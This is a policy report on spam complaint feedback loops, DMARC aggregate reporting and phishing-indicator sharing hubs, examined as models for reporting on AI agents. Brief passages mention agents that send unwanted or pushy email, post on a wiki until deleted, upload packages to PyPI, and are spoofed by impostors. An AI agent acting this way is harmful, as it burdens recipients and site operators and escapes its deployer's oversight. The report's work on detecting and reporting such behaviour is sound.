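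A sender's complaint rate depends heavily on the denominator. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* define the rate as the share of messages reaching the inboxes of "engaged" recipients that are then marked as spam. Suppose Gmail's filter had sent 30,000 of the 50,000 messages to spam folders. The same 60 complaints would then be 0.3% of the 20,000 messages that reached an inbox. A sender that divided by all the messages it sent would still get 0.12% and think it was well within the limit. In a more extreme example from Falk, 10 complaints are 0.1% of the 10,000 messages sent but 2% of the 500 that reached the inbox, which is probably enough for immediate blocking.

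Yahoo's own dashboard could mislead a sender in the same way. When Yahoo introduced it, Moore, a product manager there, wrote that it shows a complaint rate next to a count of delivered messages. EmailKarma's *Yahoo Sender Hub introduces new tools* points out that the rate covers only mail in the inbox, while the count also includes mail in the spam folder.

Filtering can also make bad mail look good. If Gmail responds to the 0.3% complaint rate by letting only 100 of the next 50,000 messages reach an inbox, and recipients are as likely to complain as before, the expected number of complaints is 0.3. The dashboard will then most likely show a rate of zero. Google warns senders about this and advises them to treat an extremely low rate as a possible sign of inaccurate data.

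Timing causes a smaller distortion. Providers tend to count a complaint on the day the recipient makes it, not the day the message was sent. A company that sends only on weekdays may get a few complaints on Saturday from people catching up on their mail, and Falk warns that the resulting complaint rate could exceed 100%. The problem would be worse for harms that take months to emerge.

### Why senders take part

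If a sender ignores complaints, less of its mail will get through. Yahoo's *Complaint Feedback Loop* warns that each spam report damages the sender's reputation, and offers enrolment as a way to limit the damage. Falk says a provider may regard the reports as sufficient notice and start blocking the sender's mail. Gmail rejects or marks as spam almost all mail from domains with the lowest of its four reputation grades.

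Email platforms have an even stronger reason to pay attention to complaints, because their customers often share network addresses. Google's *Email sender guidelines* state that one sender's activity affects the reputation of everyone who uses the same address. If a platform tolerates one reckless customer, its other customers' receipts and password resets may stop arriving. The platform can also see which customer is responsible and close the account.

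The threat matters less to a sender willing to abandon its domain for a new one. The effect of the loops themselves is also uncertain. Falk expects attentive senders to receive fewer complaints, which is plausible, but the recommendations contain no measurements of this effect. They also come from practitioners, including companies that send mail in bulk. Even a sender that received no reports would have some reason to behave well if providers filtered its mail according to complaints.

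### List washing

A company that buys 50,000 addresses and gets 60 complaints could stop using bought lists, or it could delete the 60 complainers and keep mailing the other 49,940, which is called list washing. If the same few people make most of the complaints, the complaint rate falls sharply after a couple of rounds of deletions, while nearly everyone on the list still gets mail they never asked for.

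Individual reports make it easy for a sender to wash its list, that is, to remove the people who complain without fixing what they complained about. Providers do ask senders to remove complainers, and Yahoo says it sends reports so that the sender can suppress that recipient. Falk also asks the sender to find and fix the underlying problem. But the sender does not have to tell the provider what it did, and the provider sees the same falling complaint rate whether the sender fixed the problem or only washed its list. That also makes it difficult to know how common list washing is.

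Washing a mailing list, or removing the people who complain, makes the complaint rate a poor measure of how unwelcome the mail is. Once the likeliest complainers have gone, the rate describes only the people who remain. Washing still does some good, because the people who objected no longer get the mail, and they may be the ones who minded most.

Withholding complainers' names is a better way to keep senders from simply deleting them from the list. A sender that receives only Gmail's complaint percentages has to change the campaign, send less or choose its recipients more carefully. Saini's *How to set up the feedback loop for Gmail?* says Google deliberately designed the loop to detect abuse, not to remove complainers. The page is a software company's help article and Saini's source is unclear, but the explanation fits Google's advice to email platforms. The drawback is that even a well-meaning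 sender cannot stop emailing complainers unless they also unsubscribe.

Deployers could similarly wash complaints about agents. The software company could add every complainer to a do-not-contact list without changing the agent's instructions. A collector that wants deployers to fix their agents should give them totals by type of failure, and pass on individual reports only when a particular person needs a remedy.

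### Complaints about mail the recipient asked for

Some people report mail they signed up for. Falk writes that they may have forgotten the subscription, pressed the wrong button or marked a whole mailbox as spam by accident. Others find unsubscribing confusing and use the spam button because they trust it more. In one of Falk's examples, a customer reports the airline tickets he has just bought as spam. The airline should probably ignore the complaint, because he will be very annoyed if his other tickets don't arrive.

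Falk mainly addresses this problem by defining spam, for the purposes of a feedback loop, as any message the recipient chooses to complain about, whatever the sender intended. By that definition, a complaint about a forgotten newsletter is accurate because the person no longer wants it. The sender should stop mailing that person in all but a few cases, such as a list they pay for or messages from an employer. This works because the sender loses very little by dropping one name from a mailing list.

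Acting on a few complaints works less well when the consequences are bigger. Benecke describes someone who sends an invitation to friends, one of whom marks it as spam. If the email service suspends accounts too hastily, the sender could lose access to their mail. Benecke suggests looking at an account's age and history before suspending it. If one or two complaints came in about an agent that handles a customer's bookings, the same caution would apply before shutting it down.

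Making it easier to unsubscribe also reduces mistaken complaints. Google and Yahoo require promotional mail from bulk senders to include a one-click unsubscribe option, and Google says unwanted messages without one are more likely to attract spam reports. The remaining mistakes do limited harm to comparisons over time. If a company's customers press the wrong button about as often every week, a sudden doubling of complaints still means something has changed. Falk notes that 10 complaints a day could be normal for a company that sends 300,000 emails a month but a sign of serious trouble for another sender.

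### What carries over to agents

Part of the system already exists for agents that send email. If the software company signs its mail and enrols with Yahoo, it will receive complaints about its agent even if the recipient doesn't know that an agent wrote the message. Somebody at the company would have to read the reports, because a script that only deletes addresses would hide the problem. The company could also use a Gmail label to compare agent-written mail with mail from its human staff, which takes little effort and reveals nothing about individual recipients.

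However, complaint totals would mostly miss small campaigns. With 500 emails, one complaint is 0.2% and two are 0.4%, so one more complaint can put the sender over the limit. Gmail would probably show no figure, since Google may hold back data on days with little mail. An agent that writes from a free webmail account is even harder to reach, because the webmail company may close the account but has no particular reason to know who runs the agent.

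The developer of the model has no part in the feedback loop. Suppose a new version of a model makes the agents of 2,000 small companies pushier, and each company gets two or three extra complaints. No company would notice much, although the extra complaints would total about 5,000. Yahoo and Google would receive many of them, but they sort complaints by domain and have no field for the model that wrote the email.

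The mailbox provider's position is the hardest part of an email feedback loop to reproduce elsewhere. Yahoo supplies the complaint button, knows how many messages the sender's other recipients got, and can refuse the next one. A few companies of this size cover so many mailboxes that a sender can't ignore them. Some other platforms have part of this power. PyPI can count uploads and remove a package, as it did with Claude's, but it had no working way to contact Anthropic. The operator of an independent wiki or small online shop sees only that site's visitors. The operator can block an agent's network address, but the deployer then loses access to just one site out of millions and has little reason to find out why.

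## DMARC aggregate reports and what they reveal to domain owners

DMARC is an email reporting system that lets domain owners learn about mail that strangers send in their name. Complaint feedback loops don't cover this mail, because they only show a company what recipients thought of the mail it sent itself. Under DMARC, the owner of a domain publishes a policy for mail that fails sender checks, along with an address for reports. Mail servers that receive messages bearing the domain's name can then send back daily counts of where the messages came from and whether they passed. Software does the counting, so the reports don't depend on recipients making complaints.

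A group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal developed DMARC, which dates from 2012. The current rules came out in May 2026. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the protocol, also known as RFC 9989. Brotman (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*, set out the format of the counts, known as RFC 9990. (RFC 9991 covers reports on individual failed messages, which most receivers refuse to send for privacy reasons.)

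### How a receiver checks a message

SPF and DKIM each confirm a domain, but that domain may not be the one the reader sees. A fraudster can pass SPF with their own domain and still put a bank's address in the "From" line.

DMARC closes this gap by comparing the two. A message passes only if the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the "From" line, which Herr and Levine call alignment. Under the default setting, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation, so mail.example.com matches example.com. Under the strict setting, they must be identical.

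Suppose the software company from the earlier examples owns softwareco.example. It publishes this record in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names:

```
_dmarc.softwareco.example  TXT
"v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:dmarc@softwareco.example"
```

The p tag sets the company's policy for failing mail. The company can use "none" to express no preference, "quarantine" to ask receivers to treat the mail as suspicious, or "reject" to declare that the mail is not a valid use of its name. Receivers make the final decision, but under the standard they must not reject a message solely because of the policy. The rua tag holds the address for reports, and receivers must not send any if the tag is missing.

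A company doesn't have to enrol anywhere to receive DMARC reports, as it would for Yahoo's feedback loop. Any mail server can look up the company's DMARC record and find the address for reports. Herr and Levine wanted to avoid prior agreements between senders and receivers because email has too many of both. AI agents present the same problem, since their deployers have usually never heard of the websites and people the agents reach.

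### The fields of a report

Each report comes from one receiver and typically covers one day. It opens with the receiver's name, a contact address, an identifier and the start and end of the period. Next comes the policy that the receiver found in the DNS. The rest consists of records, one for each combination of sending machine and results. This is an invented record for mail from a supplier that runs customer surveys:

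```
<record>
  <row>
    <source_ip>198.51.100.40</source_ip>
    <count>310</count>
    <policy_evaluated>
      <disposition>none</disposition>
      <dkim>fail</dkim>
      <spf>fail</spf>
    </policy_evaluated>
  </row>
  <identifiers>
    <envelope_from>surveymailer.example</envelope_from>
    <header_from>softwareco.example</header_from>
  </identifiers>
  <auth_results>
    <spf>
      <domain>surveymailer.example</domain>
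      <result>pass</result>
    </spf>
  </auth_results>
</record>
```

The receiver got 310 messages from one network address. The disposition is the action the receiver took under the DMARC policy, and in this case it took none. The "header_from" field holds the domain that readers saw.

SPF appears twice in the record, with opposite results. The last part shows the raw result, which is a pass because the machine was entitled to send for surveymailer.example. The upper part shows that SPF fails for DMARC because surveymailer.example doesn't match softwareco.example. The difference is useful because the raw result identifies the supplier.

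An aggregate report contains no message text, subject lines or individual email addresses. Google's *About DMARC reports* says a domain can receive hundreds of reports a day and recommends paying a specialist service to read them.

### A worked example

Suppose a large mailbox provider sends the software company a report with three records.

| Source | Messages | DMARC result | In the company's own logs? |
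|---|---|---|---|
| The company's mail server | 9,400 | Pass | Yes |
| A survey supplier that the company forgot about | 310 | Fail | No |
| A machine on an unknown network | 1,250 | Fail | No |

The provider received 10,960 messages in the company's name, and 1,560 of them, or 14%, failed DMARC. The company's server sent and logged the other 9,400, so its logs contain none of the failures. The supplier's server logged 310 of the failed messages, which were surveys. An unknown sender sent the remaining 1,250 from a machine that the company has never had access to. An accountant might have found the supplier from its invoices, but the accounts would not have shown the unknown network.

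Domain owners forget suppliers often enough that the DMARC standard addresses the problem. Herr and Levine write that in all but the simplest setups, an owner can overlook a server or not know about an arrangement with an outside sender. They advise owners to start with the policy "none" and read the reports, possibly for many months, before asking receivers to block anything. If the software company had started with "reject", receivers might have blocked its own surveys.

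The 1,250 messages may be forgeries, or an employee may have posted one message to a discussion list with 1,250 subscribers at that provider. The list's server would pass SPF only for its own domain, and if it altered the text, it would break the DKIM signature. Many lists now rewrite the "From" line to avoid these failures. Receivers can also mark a record as mailing-list traffic when they make an exception for it. The company would still have to look up who owns the network before accusing anyone.

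### Sending reports to somebody else

If the company hires a specialist at analyser.example to read its reports, it changes the rua address to one at that domain. Before sending anything there, each receiver has to check that the specialist agreed:

1. The receiver notices that analyser.example and softwareco.example belong to different organisations.
2. It looks up the name softwareco.example._report._dmarc.analyser.example in the DNS.
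3. If it finds a record there beginning "v=DMARC1", the specialist has accepted the reports and the receiver sends them.
4. If it finds no such record, it must ignore the address.

Only the owner of analyser.example can publish that record. Without the check, an attacker could put a victim's address in the attacker's own DMARC record and then send failing mail to many servers, which would flood the victim with reports. The specialist can stop the reports at any time by deleting the record, although receivers may take a while to notice.

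### What changed in 2026

The previous standard, RFC 7489, was published in 2015 as an informational document outside the IETF's normal process. Its three replacements are on the IETF's standards track. Brotman's list of changes to aggregate reports is mostly housekeeping, such as a clearer file structure, a more regular identifier and firmer rules on how many domains one report may cover. A report on a DKIM signature must now include the selector, which identifies the key that signed the message.

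Two other changes matter more for agents. Reports now have defined places for extensions, so a later standard could add new kinds of data without replacing the format. The check on outside addresses, which RFC 7489 only recommended, is now compulsory.

### Who asks for reports and who sends them

The most detailed study of DMARC reporting, *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023), predates the new standard. It examined both the domain owners who request reports and the mail receivers that send them. To study the owners, the researchers repeatedly scanned the DNS records of domains under .com, .net, .org and .se from January 2022 to January 2023. They found about 5.9 million DMARC records, which covered roughly 7% of the domains set up to receive mail. Of those records, 49% included a request for reports, so the owners of only about one mail-receiving domain in 30 had asked for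 them.

Popular websites were much more likely to have a DMARC record and to request reports. Among the 10,000 most visited, 45% had a record and 87% of those requested reports. At the bottom of the top million, the figures were 14% and 63%.

About 70% of the domains that requested reports had them sent to an outside domain, and seven outside domains accounted for 43% of the reporting arrangements. A few specialist firms can therefore see patterns across many companies that no single company could see in its own reports. Owners turned to these firms because they found the files too tedious to read, so nobody had to set up a central collector.

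Of the DMARC records that named an outside domain to receive reports, 26%, or about 520,000, had no matching authorisation. A receiver that followed the rules would not have sent those reports, and the domain owners might have assumed that nothing was wrong because they received none.

Ashiq and colleagues opened accounts with seven email providers known to send reports, then mailed those accounts from their own domain while varying its DMARC record. Four of the seven (Gmail, Google's business email service, Yahoo and QQ) skipped the check on outside addresses, as did OpenDMARC, a popular free program. An attacker could list 50 of a victim's addresses in a DMARC record and send Yahoo one email of about 200 bytes. Yahoo would then send the victim 50 reports, totaling about 1,150 times as much data as the attacker had sent. Google filed the problem as a priority-3 bug, Yahoo dismissed it as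 non-critical, and the other providers didn't reply.

The 520,000 owners with faulty settings could still get reports from Gmail and Yahoo, because neither provider checked for the authorisation. If the big providers now follow RFC 9990, many of those owners will lose their reports until somebody fixes the settings.

The completeness of the reports is harder to judge. Because Ashiq and colleagues chose providers that already sent reports, their tests can't show what share of all receivers do so. In their survey of mail operators, 26 of 63 (41%) said they sent reports, but the respondents came from professional mailing lists and were probably keener than average. The study also didn't compare the counts in the reports with the number of messages sent. An easy way to do this would be to send 1,000 messages to each provider and check whether its reports show 1,000.

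DMARC's design leaves some gaps in aggregate reports. Sending reports is voluntary, and Herr and Levine list limited resources, policies against sharing data and privacy concerns as the usual reasons for declining. Some servers also reject a message as soon as it fails SPF, before they receive the "From" line. Without that line they can't identify the domain it named, so the message is never counted. The total a domain owner sees is therefore usually a minimum.

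More recent measurements suggest that DMARC has spread quickly. Google and Yahoo began requiring it of large senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. All three recommend asking for reports, but none requires it. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement that found DMARC records at around half of the million most popular domains, though fewer than 20% used "quarantine" or "reject". The paper's own daily scans of the top 100,000 domains over eight months found owners moving towards settings that protect better against forgery. These scans cover what owners publish, so they can't show how many receivers send reports or whether the counts in those reports are right.

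### Authorised mail can still do harm

A DMARC pass means that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name. Herr and Levine state explicitly that it implies no judgement about the message or the owner. If the software company's agent sends its 500 unwanted sales emails through the company's own server, and all 500 go to the provider in the example, they are among the 9,400 messages that passed. The unwanted emails therefore appear in the part of the report that looks healthiest.

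A failure doesn't establish harm either. Customers may have been glad to get the 310 surveys. The 1,250 unknown messages might have gone to spam folders, or one might have cost somebody their savings, and the record would be the same. A disposition of "none" means only that the receiver took no action under the DMARC policy. Other filters may still have blocked the message, and the count includes messages blocked that way.

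DMARC reports contain authentication data, meaning facts about who was entitled to use a domain name. Spam complaints are a rough kind of harm data, because a person objected to something. Authentication data is much easier to collect. Software can check every message, so small problems aren't missed and the total number of messages provides a denominator for failure rates. But software can count only what it can check, and it can't determine from a header whether the recipient wanted the message.

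Complaints and DMARC reports each reveal problems the other misses. Yahoo sends complaints to the domain that signed a message, so the software company would not receive complaints about the 1,250 possible forgeries, but its DMARC reports would include those messages. The company would learn of complaints about the 500 sales emails through the feedback loop, while DMARC would show nothing wrong.

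DMARC also protects only the exact domain name. If a fraudster registers softwarec0.example, with a zero, and sets it up properly, its mail passes DMARC and the fraudster receives the reports.

### Impostors and forgotten agents

Both of the failing rows have a counterpart among agents.

The unknown network corresponds to an impostor. Somebody could run an agent that contacts shops, claims to be buying for the software company and orders goods on credit. The company's logs would have no record of these orders, because its own agent didn't place them, so the company would find out when the invoices arrived. If each shop sent a daily count of agents using the company's name, the company could spot the impostor within a day or so.

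The equivalent of the forgotten supplier is a company's own agent acting through a connection that nobody remembers. An employee might have connected an agent to an outside automation service for a trial and then left the company, and the agent might still be opening support tickets on other companies' websites every night. The automation service has the logs, but the company has no reason to ask for them.

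The German wiki is the closest real case. Its moderator was deleting posts by OpenAI's agents weeks before the company seems to have noticed, and a daily count sent to OpenAI could have alerted it much sooner. But the agents gave the wiki no verifiable sign that they were OpenAI's, so even with a reporting system, the moderator's software could not have determined where to send the count.

A company can already give an agent that sends email its own subdomain, such as agent.softwareco.example, which then gets separate records in every DMARC aggregate report. If the agent's log lists 500 messages and the reports add up to 2,300, either the agent is sending mail that it doesn't log or somebody else is using its subdomain. A total below 500 would mean little, since many receivers don't report. Comparing the totals could reveal an agent that sends far too many emails, but not one that sends the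 expected number of bad emails.

### What counts about agents would require

The main thing missing for similar reports on AI agents is a compulsory name for the deployer. Herr and Levine acknowledge that the "From" line has always been trivially easy to forge, but they built DMARC on it partly because it is the only sender identifier that every message must have. An agent that visits a website or opens an account doesn't have to name its deployer, so receivers would need a field for the name and some reason to refuse agents that leave it blank. They would also need a way to verify the name, perhaps through cryptographic agent identity, because otherwise an impostor's actions would be counted as the real company's. The reporting address would be easy to provide, because a deployer could publish it in the DNS as domain owners do now.

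Receivers would also have to agree on what to count. Email has an obvious unit, the message, but an agent that buys a pair of shoes may load 40 pages, log in, fill a basket and pay. If one shop counts page loads and another counts purchases, their totals can't be added together. Separate counts of accounts opened, messages posted, orders placed and files uploaded would probably work better than a single number.

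Someone also has to do the counting. Many mail servers were already running SPF and DKIM checks, so much of the data for DMARC reports already existed. A volunteer who looks after a wiki has nothing similar and shouldn't have to build it. Web hosting companies and the makers of wiki software and shop platforms are better placed to do so, because one update could reach thousands of sites, but they would need a motive. Länge and colleagues attribute part of DMARC's growth to the large providers' requirements, and no equally powerful group of websites yet demands anything comparable from agents.

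Even then, the counts would be authentication data. A website could add a harm column, such as the number of an agent's posts that moderators deleted, if the report format had extension points like those in RFC 9990. But Brotman strongly discourages receivers from using those extensions to disclose whether mail went to the inbox or the spam folder, because a spammer could use that information to learn how the filter works. A malicious deployer could use deletion counts the same way, changing its agent's posts each day until the moderators stopped noticing them. Websites could reduce the risk by releasing only weekly totals, or only totals above a certain size, but an honest deployer would then take longer to learn that its agent was causing trouble.

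## Observational studies of phishing and fraud data sharing

A single fraud usually leaves traces at several companies. A hosting company may have hosted the fake website, a phone network carried the text message, and two banks handled the money. Each company sees one piece and may not recognise it as part of a fraud. Since the early 2000s, companies have pooled this data through consortia, and researchers have measured how much each company was missing. The researchers observed companies that did and didn't share data but didn't choose which ones shared, so their results are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would give.

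### From one scam to a shared list

Suppose a man gets a text about a parcel and types his details into a fake delivery page. The next day a caller claiming to be from his bank persuades him to move £4,000 to a "safe" account. He realises what has happened and phones his real bank.

1. The bank writes down the web address, the caller's phone number and the number of the account that received the money. Fraud teams call these indicators, because they may turn up again in other people's cases.
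2. The bank submits them to a hub in an agreed format, with the type of fraud and the name of the brand that the criminals imitated.
3. The hub looks for matches. If another bank submitted the same account number last week, the two cases are probably connected. The hub or the submitter also scores how reliable each indicator is.
4. Other members download the indicators. A browser maker can block the page, and the bank holding the "safe" account can investigate its customer.

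The hub doesn't need the victim's name, because the indicators describe the criminals' equipment.

The oldest large hub belongs to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that has distributed confirmed phishing addresses among its members since 2004. APWG's *eCrime eXchange (eCX)* lists six types of data members now exchange: phishing web addresses, phishing emails, network addresses, domain names, cryptocurrency wallets and phone numbers used to send scam texts. Every member signs the same data-sharing agreement, so companies don't have to negotiate separate contracts with each other. Each record has a confidence score and can be traced to its submitter.

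It is hard to say how much data goes in. APWG's main page gives hundreds of thousands of new records a month for all six types together, but the undated page *eCrime eXchange* gives well over a million for phishing addresses alone. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts more than two billion data elements a month going out to members, but this measures traffic, since one record has many fields and many members may download it. The report's count of 1,069,681 phishing sites between April and June 2026 is more useful. APWG counts sites rather than web addresses because criminals may advertise one site through thousands of addresses, which would make one fraud look like thousands.

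The Global Signal Exchange is newer and broader. Oxford Information Labs, a British non-profit, launched it in January 2025 with Google as co-founder. It was tracking 380 million signals (its word for indicators) when GovTech Singapore published *First government agency to join the GSE*, and 1.2 billion by June 2026, according to Tarre's *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model* (2026). In July it expanded from 60 data feeds to 95, partly by adding groups who keep scammers talking to waste their time. Members of the public send these groups screenshots during live scams, and software extracts the web addresses, phone numbers and wallets. Somos' *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams* (2026) announced a further link to phone-number records in September.

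Both hubs get most of their data from organisations, which is sensible because few victims report. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, found that 75% had encountered a scam in the previous year and 9% had lost money, but only 3% had reported one to the authorities. Even if everyone who reported had lost money, two-thirds of those who lost money did not report it to the authorities. APWG also complains that attempts to forward phishing messages to it sometimes fail because email filters correctly recognise the messages as harmful and block them.

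### Fake bank pages that the wrong firm knew about

Banks often hire specialist companies to get fake versions of their websites removed. In the 2000s these take-down firms thought they removed a site within a few hours, but the security researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that the sites lasted a few days on average.

Both figures could be right, because a take-down firm could only time the removal of sites it knew about, and it never learned of many others. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, examined six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two take-down firms that shared their lists with the researchers but not with each other. Each firm had found pages imitating the other's clients, but it had no contract to remove them and didn't tell the other firm.

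The two researchers monitored every site until it disappeared, then compared the sites that the responsible firm knew about promptly with the rest. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible firm never learned of them, and about two days longer when the firm learned of them after somebody else had. The gap was clearest for banks that criminals attacked often, and smaller but not trivial for small credit unions that faced only a handful of attacks.

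Tyler Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that more than a third of all the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the firm responsible for removing them. These firms were large, with about 50 to 100 client banks each, and could typically remove a page within 24 hours of hearing about it.

This does not prove that sharing would have removed the sites five days sooner, because the pages a firm missed may have differed from those it found. Criminals who hid their pages well may also have chosen hosts that were slow to respond, in which case telling the firm would have saved less than five days. Some of the two-day difference could appear even if the firm's knowledge had no effect. A site must stay up for a while to be discovered late, so the sites discovered late will include few that vanished within hours.

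The five-day figure doesn't suffer from that problem, and may even be too low, because a site that disappeared quickly gave the firm little time to find it. The explanation is also simple: a company can't ask for the removal of a page it has never heard of. Moore and Clayton were more puzzled that the unknown pages ever came down, and guessed that other people had complained directly to the hosting companies. (Experiments on sending such notices come closer to settling how well they work.)

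The researchers estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They called the underlying model "rough and ready", and money at risk is not necessarily stolen. But the estimate may also be too low, because they had data from only two firms and several others were in the business.

The most relevant finding for agents is that take-down firms removed the phishing pages they knew about within hours, while the pages they missed stayed up for days. The firms' records of quick removals were accurate but didn't include the missed pages. A deployer that measures how quickly it fixes the failures it knows about could be misled in the same way.

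### Paid lists with almost nothing in common

Large organisations also buy lists of indicators from companies that study hackers. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared the lists of two leading vendors with each other and with four large free ones. They found almost no overlap, so even an expensive list may omit much of what is known.

The researchers then narrowed the comparison to 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators on one vendor's list also appeared on the other's. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average. A warning that arrives a month late is useless against a phishing page that lasts a few days, although hacking groups may keep their equipment for longer.

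Buying both lists would give a customer nearly twice the protection only if the indicators are correct and attacks are actually coming from them. The overlap figures don't measure how many attacks either list would have stopped. The vendors could also be using the same name for somewhat different groups of hackers. Still, the study shows that a company with one expensive list shouldn't assume it knows most of what other companies know.

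Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid lists. They seemed less troubled by poor coverage than one might expect, and cared more about saving their analysts' time. Staff at a company that runs an agent would probably feel the same, and may give more attention to ten reports that have been sorted and checked than to a complete file of 10,000.

### Four thousand volunteers

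In 2020, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which published a free list of malicious domains. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed the project to see whether a group this large would find threats that the security industry had missed.

Most of the domains on the coalition's list (58.4%) were already known to abuse-detection systems when the coalition added them. Among domains related to COVID-19 the figure was only 25.1%, so the volunteers did find new threats on the subject that had brought them together, but those domains made up only a few per cent of the list.

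The coalition's quality check was largely to blame. Before adding a domain, its software looked it up on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security products, and the domain had to pass a high threshold. This kept false alarms low. But if a volunteer was the first to spot a scam site, the site would fail the check because the security products had no record of it. Many of the volunteers' own submissions never made the list.

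A collector of reports about agents could easily repeat this mistake by accepting a complaint only when a deployer's monitoring or an automated classifier confirms it. This would discard the failures that those systems miss, which are the reason for collecting complaints. The collector would do better to hold an unconfirmed report until a second, unrelated person sends a similar one.

More recent work suggests that speed is not the main obstacle to sharing simple indicators. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) gathered about six million records from ten public sources, covering 2014 to 2023. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in these sources at least as early as on VirusTotal. But web addresses and malware signatures made up more than 90% of the records. Information that takes judgement was much scarcer and less reliable, and 19% of the records describing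 who was behind an attack contained errors. People share a web address quickly because they can copy and paste it. Explaining what an agent did wrong would take much longer, so few people would do it.

### What happened after companies shared

Measuring whether sharing reduces fraud is much harder than counting indicators, and most of the available figures come from the hubs and their members. Salivio (2026), in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early*, reports several of them:

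- Singapore's government technology agency contributed 180,000 signals linked to real cases and financial losses. Other members used them to find at least 80,000 more accounts, websites and other tools that scammers were using.
- Singapore's signals alone led Meta to take down over 30,000 fraudulent entities on Facebook and Instagram in the five months to February 2026.
- Before the 2026 World Cup, Visa noticed unusual payments and domains and passed the details to Meta, which removed a network of fake Facebook pages.
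- All 12 fake FIFA domains that the FBI later warned about were already in the exchange's data.

The Meta removals are the most persuasive of these, because "alone" implies that Meta had no other grounds for acting. But we can't tell how much money they saved without knowing how many of the 30,000 removals were mistakes, or how quickly the scammers came back under new names. The Visa case is useful because it shows how evidence of a fraud can be split between a payments company, which saw the money, and a social network, which saw the pages.

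I find the FIFA domains less impressive than the exchange seems to, judging from the announcement, because their significance depends on how many other domains it had flagged. In a collection of more than a billion signals, finding 12 particular domains afterwards is much easier than picking them out beforehand. If the exchange's seven search patterns matched 50 domains, including these 12 would be remarkable, but if they matched 50,000, nobody could have acted on the list without blocking many innocent sites.

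### Why companies keep data to themselves

If firm A shares a fake page that imitates firm B's client, A does the work and B's client benefits. Both firms would gain if both shared, but each gains more by taking the other's data and sharing none. The hubs do little to forbid this free riding. Oxford Information Labs' *Terms & Conditions for Data Sharing and Use* (2025) state that nothing commits a contributor to provide "any volume" of data, and a company can subscribe without contributing. APWG has more than 2,200 participating enterprises but describes its contributors as "scores upon scores of institutions". This gap is consistent with most members only taking data, but doesn't prove it, because many of those institutions submit on behalf of others.

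A reader of Moore and Clayton's blog post suggested that the take-down firms faced an assurance game, in which each firm is willing to share as long as it trusts its rivals to do the same. A contract that binds all the firms at once would then be enough, without punishments to deter cheating. Moore and Clayton left the question for future work, but they pointed out that banks would gain from universal sharing and could demand it because they paid the take-down firms. Antivirus companies had exchanged samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s.

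Eric Olson, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance, replied that forced sharing would make matters worse. He argued that finding phishing pages takes expensive technology and staff, and that a firm forced to give its findings to weaker competitors would invest elsewhere, leaving banks with the least competent suppliers. Olson had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his argument has some merit. Moore told Harvard Magazine that attempts to persuade firms to share had failed, so they evidently considered their lists worth protecting.

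The Global Signal Exchange lets contributors charge commercial users for their data and sets separate terms for academic and public-safety users. This rewards the firms that invest, but it also puts a price on information that would do the most good if everyone had it. APWG charges for membership too. Its membership page lists annual dues of up to $15,000, which is a small sum for a bank but a large one for a volunteer who runs a wiki.

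Companies also worry about being sued by someone they wrongly accuse. Contributors to the exchange supply data "as is", and the terms cap each side's total liability at £5,000 or less for most claims. These terms protect members from one another, but a shop that loses customers because a member listed its website by mistake never signed them and could still sue.

Embarrassment can also discourage reporting, because a bank that reports a fraud is admitting that criminals got past it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group keeps its members' names confidential because electronic crime is "a sensitive subject". AI developers have at least as much reason to be reluctant to report, since a report about an agent may concern their own product's misconduct and not just an outsider's crime.

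### Rules that change who pays

Law can give companies a reason to share data by making them pay for frauds they could have stopped. In October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank pays first and recovers half from the bank that received the money. In the parcel scam, the two banks would lose about £2,000 each.

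Before that, the receiving bank had much less to lose from holding a fraudster's account. Now it has a direct financial reason to want the account number early, and the victim's bank has a reason to send it. Reimbursement also encourages victims to report fraud, because they must do so to be reimbursed. The prospect of reimbursement may make some customers less careful, and the rules allow banks to refuse claims for gross negligence.

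The phone network that carried the text message pays nothing under this scheme, and neither does a social network that sells a scammer an advertisement. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, describes a general problem in which technology and phone companies can see a scam being prepared, banks are often the first to learn that it succeeded, and the law treats the two groups so differently that they have too little reason to cooperate. Maxwell's research programme, sponsored by the anti-fraud software company Nasdaq Verafin, surveyed 37 fraud-data platforms. About 91% of respondents rated cross-border sharing very important or essential, but when asked about their actual practice, they most commonly reported no significant cooperation with foreign platforms.

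Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies in those sectors must take reasonable steps against scams and pass what they learn to the regulator, or face fines that can reach tens of millions of Australian dollars. The law also partly addresses companies' fear of being sued by protecting them when they temporarily block something they reasonably suspect is a scam, for up to 28 days while they investigate.

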